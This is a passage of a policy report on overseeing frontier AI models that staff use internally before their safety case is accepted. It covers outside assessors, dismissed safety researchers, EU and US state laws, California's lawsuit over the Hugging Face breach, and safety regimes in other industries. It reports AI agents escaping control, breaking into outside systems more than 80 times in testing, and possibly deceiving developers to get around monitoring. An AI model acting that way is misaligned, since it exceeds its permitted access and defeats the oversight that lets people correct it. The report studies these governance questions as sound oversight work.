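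None of the four organisations can stop OpenAI from using a model. The closest they come is through the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce will give it complete findings, including anything Transluce cannot publish, and can take disputes about access or cuts directly to the committee. A finding about an unreleased model could therefore reach a body that can delay its release. Whether the committee would also tell employees to stop using the model depends on its oversight role, which OpenAI has described only loosely.

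The pilot assessments may also come too late for particular models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day after announcing them, about two weeks before Transluce would start, though it never presented them as checks on that release. Google DeepMind expected its 2025 safety case to stay valid for only four months, which is the length of Apollo's whole assessment, so an assessor who reports at the end may describe models that staff have already replaced.

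Transluce expects to begin a follow-up in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, on how test results affect decisions to release models. This would be more useful for judging who can refuse a safety case, because an assessor could see whether a bad result had ever delayed a release.

### Employee-level access

On 12 September Altman had promised more than this, saying OpenAI would match Anthropic's recent pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. In October METR said such access should ideally include code and computing systems comparable to those of an employee studying similar questions, with the training code and the company's simulation tools.

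Transluce says its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR, the American public radio network, quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale as saying that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees at all. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they can have a substantive conversation. This is a serious flaw because the employee with the most to tell an assessor may be one whom managers would rather keep away.

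Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an assessment cannot be independent if the company has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, calls METR's task extremely narrow but the four projects a reasonable first step (quoted by thezvi). Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, recalls watching assessors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why the assessors had to do so, given Altman's promise.

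OpenAI replies that it is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that its terms have to balance this access against security and confidentiality. This concern is real, because outside assessors work with several developers, and a leaked training method could help a careless competitor or a hostile government. But this was equally true in September. OpenAI could have said then that employee-level access was too risky, or could explain now why it changed its mind.

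Anthropic made the pledge first, but in mid-November NPR described its programme only as something Anthropic had said it would set up. If Anthropic had gone no further by then, OpenAI was ahead in practice, though on weaker terms than either company had promised.

Better access would help outsiders find problems, but it would not give them a veto. Employees already have better access, and most of them cannot stop a use the company wants either.

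### The White House Accord

OpenAI presents its assessments as support for a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. ITPro quotes OpenAI describing its obligation as "independent assessments of our safety controls".

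The Accord is easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge because it does not specify how much the assessors must be able to see. thezvi thinks OpenAI may well be meeting the Accord, and finds it telling that the company cited it in November but not the 12 September promise.

The Accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who found a company's controls inadequate could tell the board, but the company could go on using its models, and could leave the Accord if the criticism became too awkward. The Accord adds some pressure, since a company that publicly broke an agreement with the president would risk political trouble. But that pressure depends on how much the president cares about safety, and Trump has said he does not want to slow AI down.

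Karl Koch helps people at AI companies speak out about safety. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), he argues that OpenAI had just shown the risks of self-policing by dismissing three of its researchers.

### The three dismissed researchers

OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the time it signed the Accord. All three worked on safety and had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. On 8 October they published a letter to the board, the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, they feared that OpenAI's handling of the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. They asked the company to keep its promise on outside assessors and to preserve its ability to monitor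 models' reasoning.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and that it did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He had been warning for months that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning, and he believes he was really fired for those warnings.

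Balesni said OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang wrote that the remaining employees now know they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outsiders.

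OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and had uncovered "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. They also agreed that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor models. OpenAI declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private.

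Both accounts connect the dismissals with how the three researchers handled information, and at least two of the researchers say this meant sharing information with safety organisations. They could have broken a policy while doing what they thought their jobs required. OpenAI says there was something worse, and it may be right, but nobody outside the company can check. OpenAI dismissed two other researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, and it was not publicly clear what they had leaked either.

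Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR, but five weeks later the company announced a new agreement with METR. He was still not satisfied, and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

The dismissals could still weaken the assessments, because assessors learn much from talking to staff. Employees whom OpenAI has approved to speak to Apollo know that the company dismissed Korbak, its main contact with METR, over how he communicated. Even if that decision was justified, a cautious employee who doesn't know which rule he broke will probably say less than the rules allow.

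### What protects staff who object

Whistleblower law protects some disclosures, but the company's own rules affect what staff feel able to say day to day. OpenAI removed one deterrent in May 2024 by dropping contract clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to take back stock options it had already granted, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Altman said he wanted people to feel comfortable raising concerns. Former employees can therefore criticise the company at less financial risk, as the three researchers did within days of leaving.

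That change did not make it harder for OpenAI to dismiss current employees, who are the ones who can object before a model goes into use. OpenAI says it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. An employee deciding whether to question a safety case has to take this on trust, because OpenAI keeps its reasons for dismissals private and, according to Korbak, would not put them in writing even for him.

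OpenAI could protect staff better without publishing anyone's employment record. It could give dismissed employees the reasons in writing and, for anyone working on safety, let the Safety and Security Committee examine those reasons before the dismissal takes effect. It could also specify in writing what staff may tell each assessor, so that employees who stay within those limits have a defence. These steps would not let a researcher veto the use of a model, but they would make the people who can veto it more likely to hear the researcher's objection in time.

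## What the law requires when risk is not accepted

If nobody inside a company refuses to use a doubtful model, the law might still prevent its use. Lawmakers can forbid a company to use a model until its risk is acceptable, require the company to disclose the risk, or require it to let an independent auditor check its work. Only a prohibition stops the use, because a company can keep taking a risk after disclosing it or after an auditor finds that the company follows its own procedures. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all made rules for frontier developers. Unlike the White House Accord, these laws carry penalties, but they rely mostly on disclosure.

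### The European Union's test of acceptable risk

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A company can show that it complies by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), but following the Code is not conclusive proof.

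A company that signs the Code writes a framework that sets out its criteria for accepting each risk, divides each risk into tiers and describes the protections needed at each tier. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which compares companies' policies with the Code, summarises the requirement as "clear and measurable thresholds" that the company must justify. The company then identifies a model's risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add protections and repeat the assessment.

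According to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, signatories commit to deciding "whether or not to proceed" with developing, selling or using the model based on the result. A company that has judged a risk unacceptable therefore breaks its commitment if it publishes a warning and carries on. Of the rules in the four places, this one comes closest to making acceptance a condition of use.

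CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers choose their own risk tolerance in advance. This is a weakness, because a lenient company can pass its own test with a model that a stricter company would withhold. The main check is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory must give the Office an unredacted copy of its framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also reassess the framework every 12 months once a model is on the market, or sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risks are no longer acceptable.

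### Whether the European rules cover internal use

The Code mentions the "use" of a model separately from its sale, and the guide by Delaney and colleagues treats the Code as one of three legal frameworks under which companies should report on internal use. But the Code's text, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a signatory to complete the full assessment "at least before placing the model on the market". Until then, the signatory needs to run only lighter tests at trigger points it chooses. These could include the number of staff with access, but they do not have to.

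The EU AI Act may not apply to a model that its developer uses only internally. The Act's duties fall on companies that place models on the EU market, and its recitals exclude a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A model that only writes research code in San Francisco might qualify for this exclusion. If the company later sells the model in Europe, it will also have to account for risks from the model's development, but staff may have used it for months by then.

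Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine these companies up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office supervises them, and can demand documents and test a model itself. The Commission can ask a company to add protections, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and a company that ignores the request risks the same fine. These powers are much stronger than those of any American state, but withdrawing a model from the market does not stop staff from using it.

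The AI Office also needs people who can judge the companies' reasoning. In 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter recommended that the Office's AI safety unit grow to 100 staff. They pointed to the UK AI Security Institute as proof that a government can hire leading technical experts, even though that institute has no regulation to enforce.

### California's frameworks and internal-use reports

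California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

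The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and protections when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law does not define "extensively" or state what conclusion the developer must reach. A developer could review its assessment, decide that the protections are inadequate, and give the model to its staff anyway without breaking this provision.

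The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The summary can reach the office after the use has started, and SB 53 gives the office no power to order the developer to stop.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), explains why supporters favor starting with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in ineffective policies, while late rules may leave the public exposed. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. This is a sensible way to learn about the risk but a much weaker way to control it, because the law does not specify what the state should do if a company truthfully reports that its protections are inadequate.

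A developer that breaks its own framework, misleads the public about it or fails to send a required report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers an incentive to make weaker promises, because a company that promises only to "consider" the evidence is much harder to fine for using a model internally without an accepted safety case than one that promises never to do so.

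### New York dropped its ban

New York nearly prohibited large developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban was in a 2025 version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to BillTrack50, which tracks state bills. The maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

The act still contained the ban when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* notes that the signed version required developers to have safeguards against unreasonable risk in place before deploying a frontier model. But New York often changes a law after it is signed, through a second law called a chapter amendment. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes the amendment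 Hochul later signed as the final version of the act.

That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeals the earlier article and replaces it with one modelled on California's. It removes the ban on deployment at unreasonable risk and lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Accounts of the RAISE Act written before the amendment are therefore wrong about the most important point, which is whether the law bans such deployment.

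The final act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As in California, large developers must publish and follow a framework that covers extensive internal use. They must send a new office in the Department of Financial Services a summary of their assessments of internal risk every three months, unless the office agrees to another schedule. The public cannot obtain these summaries through freedom of information requests, but the office can share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the state's attorney general.

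One provision forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and its contact people, and the developer does not have to show that any model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

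New York requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Both states require much faster notice if someone may die. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident like the Hugging Face breach, in which nobody was hurt, might not qualify.

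The definition of catastrophic risk also gives companies some leeway. It excludes information already publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, which writes a limited version of marginal risk into the law. Michael Borgia, a lawyer at Davis Wright Tremaine, told the Cybersecurity Law Report that the words "foreseeable" and "material" let companies set aside risks they can plausibly call immaterial or unforeseeable.

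### Illinois added an audit

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to none and the Senate by 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). It requires much the same framework, incident reports and internal-use summaries as the California and New York laws. It also requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states.

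The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the duty to have a framework also starts then, while the disclosure statement and whistleblower rules apply from 2027.

California and New York both considered requiring audits, but neither kept them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. An expert group advising California had recommended audits as "essential to align commercial incentives with public welfare". *SB 53*, a 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, describes a draft that would have required annual audits from 2030, to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow. Illinois's audit requirement starts two years earlier.

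A compliance audit can establish whether a company did what its framework promised, and can catch one that skipped a required test or gave the model to more staff than its rules allowed. It does not settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable, and an auditor who thinks a careful company is taking too much risk cannot stop it from using the model. For Google DeepMind's safety case, an auditor could have confirmed that the company ran all 16 of its tests, but the outside reviewers' main complaint was that the tests did not support the conclusion.

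OpenAI has endorsed the three state laws as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Members of Congress are also debating a bill that would require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

### One model and 500 employees

Suppose a company finds in February 2028 that the safety case for its new model is insufficient. It decides not to release the model but gives it to 500 employees for their ordinary work. The company earns €20 billion a year, sells other models in Europe and all three states, and has signed the EU's Code. All four regimes are fully in force in February 2028. In December 2026, only the European and Californian rules would apply.

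| Regime | Can the employees use the model? | What the company must do | Maximum penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Under the Code, only if the company judges the risk acceptable by its own criteria; the Act may not cover a purely internal model | Add protections and reassess if the risk is unacceptable | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the Act applies |
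| California | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it | Follow its framework; send the state summaries of internal risk assessments | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it | The same, and keep a disclosure statement on file | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for a missing statement |
| Illinois | Yes, unless its own framework forbids it | The same as in New York, and undergo an annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

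Under the European Code, what the company must do depends on why it judged its safety case insufficient. If the case failed because the model might help outsiders attack computer networks, the company could reasonably judge the risk acceptable for 500 trusted employees, add monitoring and go ahead. If the case failed because the model might sabotage the company's own research, limiting access to staff would not help much, and the company would have to add protections until it judged the risk acceptable. The company makes this judgement itself and may not have to show the AI Office its reasoning until it wants to sell the model.

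The Commission could fine the company up to €600 million, but only for breaching the Act, which may not apply if the company never sells the model or uses it to provide a service. The Code has no fines of its own, but if the company broke it, the company would lose its simplest way of showing compliance.

In the three states, whether a company may use a model without an accepted safety case depends on the framework the company wrote. If it promised that no model would reach staff without one, giving the model to 500 employees breaks the law in all three. The company could remove the promise first. New York requires it to publish the changed framework and a justification within 30 days, so staff might already be using the model when the public learns of the change. A company that does this openly has complied with the law, though its reputation may suffer, as Anthropic's did when it dropped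 its promise not to go ahead without adequate protections.

The state offices should learn about the risk from the next summary, which might arrive up to three months after employees start using the model. If the company sent New York no summaries for a year, and each of the four missed summaries counted as a separate violation, the penalties could reach $10 million. If internal use is worth $100 million to the company, that is a tenth of the benefit. The company would also break the law by publicly claiming that its safety case for staff use was sound, unless it made the claim in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

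In Illinois, an auditor would review the episode sometime in the following year. If the framework allowed the use, the auditor would presumably report that the company had complied. So in every state, a company with an undemanding framework could give its staff a model it could not show to be safe, describe the risk accurately and pay no penalty.

A company could cover all of this in one document. METR (2025) published a model framework that combines the EU's Code with SB 53 and includes a process for deciding whether to proceed with development, release or use. A developer that adopted that process would bind itself in California to a rule close to the European one, because the state can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks.

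### Employees who report a risk

Regulators may hear about a problem from an employee before they receive the quarterly summary. SB 53 protects staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the attorney general, a federal authority or people in the company with power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or poses a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The second ground matters because using a model without an accepted safety case may be dangerous without being illegal. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report internally.

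Most of the 500 employees would not fall under this provision, because they use the model and do not manage its risks. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report something they reasonably believe is illegal. SB 53's list of protected recipients also omits outside assessors. An employee who tells METR that a safety case is weak could therefore have less legal protection than one who tells the attorney general, even if METR would understand the problem better. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn said the company had objected to how they dealt with outside safety organisations.

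MultiState reports that legislators removed the whistleblower provisions from New York's RAISE Act before the final version. The state's general labour law still protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Illinois requires confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

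The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. In 2025, the Code's chairs considered the existing protections too limited and recommended that the AI Office open a dedicated channel with anonymous communication and clear rules about trade secrets. The Office opened a reporting channel that November. An employee still has to identify a possible breach, which is difficult when it is unclear whether the Act covers internal use.

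### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face breach and other incidents. The first page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two statutes, both much older than SB 53. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and also lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 could support a claim under it. The other lets public authorities act against a public nuisance, meaning something that interferes with the community's rights or safety.

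The state argues that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strict controls. In its complaint, the state alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and went ahead with tests despite evidence that its safeguards were insufficient. If that is true, OpenAI proceeded although it had reason to reject its own argument for safety. The allegations concern development and testing, the stages where the known break-ins happened and where the state laws on frontier AI impose few limits.

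According to the complaint, OpenAI recently admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". The complaint's introduction does not define loss of control or say how many of the incidents harmed anyone. OpenAI has said that it found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face breach, though Bonta's wording could suggest otherwise. The complaint accuses the company of refusing to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. If that is true, OpenAI is partly responsible for the uncertainty about what the number means.

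OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the breach the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. He also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, a claim that contradicts the complaint.

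Pusateri has a point about other companies, since Anthropic and Meta have disclosed break-ins by their own models. But those companies' failures would not excuse OpenAI if it misled people about its own precautions. OpenAI's improvements since July are more relevant to the nuisance claim, because a court may see less reason to order changes the company has already made. The state can reply that unauthorised contact happened again in September, after the first round of improvements.

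Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to stop breaking the law, make its testing and development safe, and give up profits from the practices he considers risky. Giving up profits could cost far more than SB 53's penalty of $1 million per violation. The testing order matters more for models whose safety is in doubt, because it could make adequate safeguards a condition of OpenAI's work, which none of the three state laws does. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the breach "entirely foreseeable". That argument could also apply to staff use, because a nuisance claim depends on the danger to the public, not on whether the company calls its work testing or deployment.

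A court would have to decide how much protection is enough, probably after hearing from opposing experts, and neither statute cited on the complaint's first page sets a standard for AI. The court would also be acting late, because the attack on Hugging Face happened four months before the state sued, and OpenAI has since released two more versions of its leading model.

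## How other industries allow use before acceptance

Regulators of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants have long decided when people may use something that has not met the normal standard. Doctors sometimes need a drug before it is approved, and a damaged aircraft may have to fly to a workshop. AI law has no equivalent rules for a model without an accepted safety case. The older rules show that regulators can control such use. However, a safety case can fail badly even after everyone has signed it, as happened with a British military aircraft lost in 2006.

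### Medicines in an emergency

A company normally has to prove to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An emergency use authorisation allows people to use an unapproved medicine, vaccine or test, or an approved one for a new purpose. It covers emergencies involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear agents, including new infectious diseases.

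FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization of Medical Products and Related Authorities* (2017) describes two separate decisions. The Secretary of Health and Human Services first declares that circumstances justify emergency use, relying on a finding of an emergency or threat by the health, defence or homeland security secretary. The FDA's commissioner may then authorise a particular product. The commissioner has to conclude that:

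- the agent can cause a serious or life-threatening disease;
- it is reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective" against it;
- the known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks;
- there is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The "may be effective" standard requires less evidence than approval does, and the FDA can consider animal and laboratory studies. But the FDA can ask for more than the minimum. In June 2020 it recommended that a COVID-19 vaccine be at least 50 percent more effective than a placebo. By May 2021 it had authorised three vaccines that had far exceeded this in large trials, according to FDA testimony (2021). Weak evidence would have been hard to defend for a vaccine given to millions of healthy people.

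The FDA must make sure, as far as the emergency permits, that recipients know the product has only emergency authorisation, what its significant risks and benefits are, how much about them is unknown, and that they can refuse the product. The manufacturer of an unapproved product has to monitor harmful effects and keep records that the FDA can inspect. The FDA can also restrict who distributes the product, who receives it and how the company advertises it. It publishes its reasons for each authorisation.

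The authorisation lasts as long as the declared emergency, unless the FDA revokes it sooner because the product is harming people, does not work or no longer meets the criteria. If it lasts more than a year, the FDA must tell the company in writing what is preventing approval and what each of them should do about it. The FDA authorised bebtelovimab, a COVID-19 treatment, in February 2022 and revoked the authorisation in December 2024 at the manufacturer's request.

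The FDA is part of the health department, and it expects many applications to come from government bodies, including that department. It is less independent of these applicants than of drug companies.

Expanded access is a separate route to unapproved drugs for seriously ill patients who have no good alternative and cannot join a clinical trial. A doctor usually applies on behalf of a single patient. The manufacturer has to agree to supply the drug, and the FDA has to find that the possible benefit justifies the risk and that the treatment will not interfere with trials. An ethics board reviews the request, and the patient gives informed consent. The FDA can accept limited evidence because the patient who hopes to benefit also bears most of the risk.

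### Aircraft that do not meet the rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration can issue a special flight permit for an aircraft that may not meet the airworthiness rules "but is capable of safe flight", according to eCFR's *Special flight permits*. The owner can use the permit to fly the aircraft to a repair base, deliver it to a buyer or move it out of danger. The owner therefore has to show only that this aircraft can safely make this flight, which is a much smaller claim than usual.

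Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), an applicant for a special flight permit must state the purpose of the flight, the route, the crew, every way in which the aircraft fails to comply with airworthiness requirements, and any restrictions needed for safety. An FAA inspector may examine the aircraft or have a certified mechanic or repair station do so, and the inspection is entered in the aircraft's records, according to *Plane Sense Chapter 7. Special Flight Permits* (2012). The FAA makes the final decision, usually through its local office, according to Aviation Consumer. The permit is valid only for the period written on it.

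Experimental certificates allow longer use. The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Certificates* lists air racing, market surveys, home-built aircraft and drones among the permitted purposes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a manufacturer that wants to demonstrate a new aircraft to customers must have a maintenance programme and first fly the aircraft for at least 50 hours, or five if it is a modified version of a certified type. The FAA can reduce those hours if the manufacturer justifies the reduction.

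Pilots of experimental aircraft must tell their passengers that the aircraft is experimental, and generally may not carry them for payment or fly over densely populated areas. Passengers can then decide whether to accept the risk, but people on the ground can't, so the rules keep the aircraft away from them.

When an AI company runs a faulty model only to diagnose it, that is somewhat like flying a damaged aircraft to a workshop for repair. If its engineers use the same model to write the company's code, that is more like carrying passengers on that flight.

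### Nuclear plants with a faulty part

Staff at a nuclear plant sometimes discover that a part doesn't match the approved design, such as a pump that is weaker than the plant's documents say. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does not require an immediate shutdown in every such case, partly because shutting down a reactor also carries some risk.

When a fault is found at a nuclear plant, the plant's licensed operators must promptly decide whether the affected system can still do its safety job. They need a reasonable expectation that it can, which is less than proof. If they decide it cannot, they must repair it within a time set by the plant's licence, often 72 hours for one of two emergency cooling systems, or shut the reactor down. If they decide it can, the plant keeps running, but the company must correct the fault on a schedule that reflects its importance. The regulator's inspectors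 work at the plant and can challenge the decision.

This arrangement is the closest of these to current AI practice because the company makes the first judgement itself. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is similar, but OpenAI wrote that rule and can change it, whereas a nuclear company needs the regulator's consent to change the limits in its licence.

In Britain, nuclear companies must periodically reassess their safety cases. Guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells inspectors that a safety case should list its unresolved issues and say when the company will resolve them. The guidance advises them to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe" and warns about a "good news culture" in which companies put difficult problems into a future action plan with uncertain dates.

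Under the same guidance, companies should show that they can control a radiological hazard before they create it. A new plant needs a safety case before its operators bring in nuclear material for the first tests, and the procedures may be stricter during those tests than in normal operation. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it best practice to commission a specific safety assessment and a safety plan for trials before equipment enters service. The known break-ins by AI models also happened at the testing stage.

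### Tolerable and acceptable risk

The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People take an acceptable risk without worrying much about it. They put up with a tolerable risk for its benefits, but only as long as someone controls it and keeps trying to reduce it.

As a rough guide, the Executive treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for workers, and above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, a company must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adopting every available precaution unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

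As an invented example, suppose a company's use of an internal AI model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected loss is $1 million a year, so a monitor that halved the risk would be worth $500,000 a year. If the monitor cost $1 million a year, it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but the British rule would probably still require it, because a cost of twice the benefit is not grossly disproportionate. If it cost $50 million a year, the company could refuse.

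Meeting a numerical target does not end the duty. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says companies commonly make the mistake of claiming they have done enough because they met a target. A company that follows the British approach therefore has to keep looking for affordable precautions even after its first approval.

The distinction between tolerable and acceptable risk helps explain how an AI company can, without contradicting itself, use a model whose safety case it has not accepted. The company can tolerate the remaining risk without regarding it as acceptable, but it has to keep reducing that risk and set a limit above which it would stop using the model. AI developers have rarely put a number on that limit, and without a number a company can call almost any risk tolerable.

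### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. According to Haddon-Cave (2017), it was the largest loss of British service personnel in a single incident in a war zone since the Falklands War, and enemy action played no part. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

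He concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed during in-flight refuelling, collected in a bay in the aircraft and caught fire on a very hot duct. Engineers had introduced the design flaws in three stages, around 1969, 1979 and 1989.

From 2002, British military aircraft had to have a safety case. BAE Systems, the Nimrod's manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of that aircraft's safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team completed the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

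Haddon-Cave found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", and deliberately did not tell the ministry how many there were. One of these was the hazard from the hot duct. The project team later rated it "Tolerable", but Haddon-Cave said it plainly was not. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

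The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, a guide from the British military's aviation safety regulator, lists some of the errors.

| What the safety case claimed | What was true |
|---|---|
| The area had equipment to detect and put out a fire | It had neither |
| The hot duct operated only while the engines were starting | It operated throughout the flight, to supply an air conditioning system |
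| Insulation kept the duct's surface cool | Some parts had no insulation, and in other places it had gaps or was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak about once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and operational aircraft had a leak every fortnight by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected most of this, but those at its base, RAF Kinloss, did not know that the safety case existed. A duct rupture on another Nimrod in November 2004 had also been a warning. At the time, the part of the ministry that supported the aircraft was under pressure to cut its costs by 20 percent in five years. The air force would probably have retired XV230 before 2006 if the replacement aircraft had not been late.

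After the accident, a coroner recommended grounding the whole fleet until certain repairs were complete. Haddon-Cave disagreed because he thought the coroner had misunderstood what "as low as reasonably practicable" means. He had promised to report at once if he found anything that affected the immediate safety of the fleet, and he never saw a need to. The Nimrods kept flying while the ministry dealt with the faults. The failed safety case therefore did not end all use, although by then many more people were looking for faults.

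In a statement on the *Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave welcomed the Ministry of Defence's decision to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for a new independent airworthiness authority. He had also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for danger instead of arguing that it was absent. The ministry later rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues.

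The Nimrod's safety case had an author, a reviewer and an accepting authority, the arrangement that many people now recommend for AI. When a damaged aircraft flies to the workshop on a special permit, the pilot normally knows what is wrong with it, because the owner has had to list every defect. The crew of XV230, a Nimrod in fully approved use, had no such list. Requiring an accepted safety case before staff use an AI model would therefore achieve little if the people who accept it assume that the model is safe and do not read the evidence.

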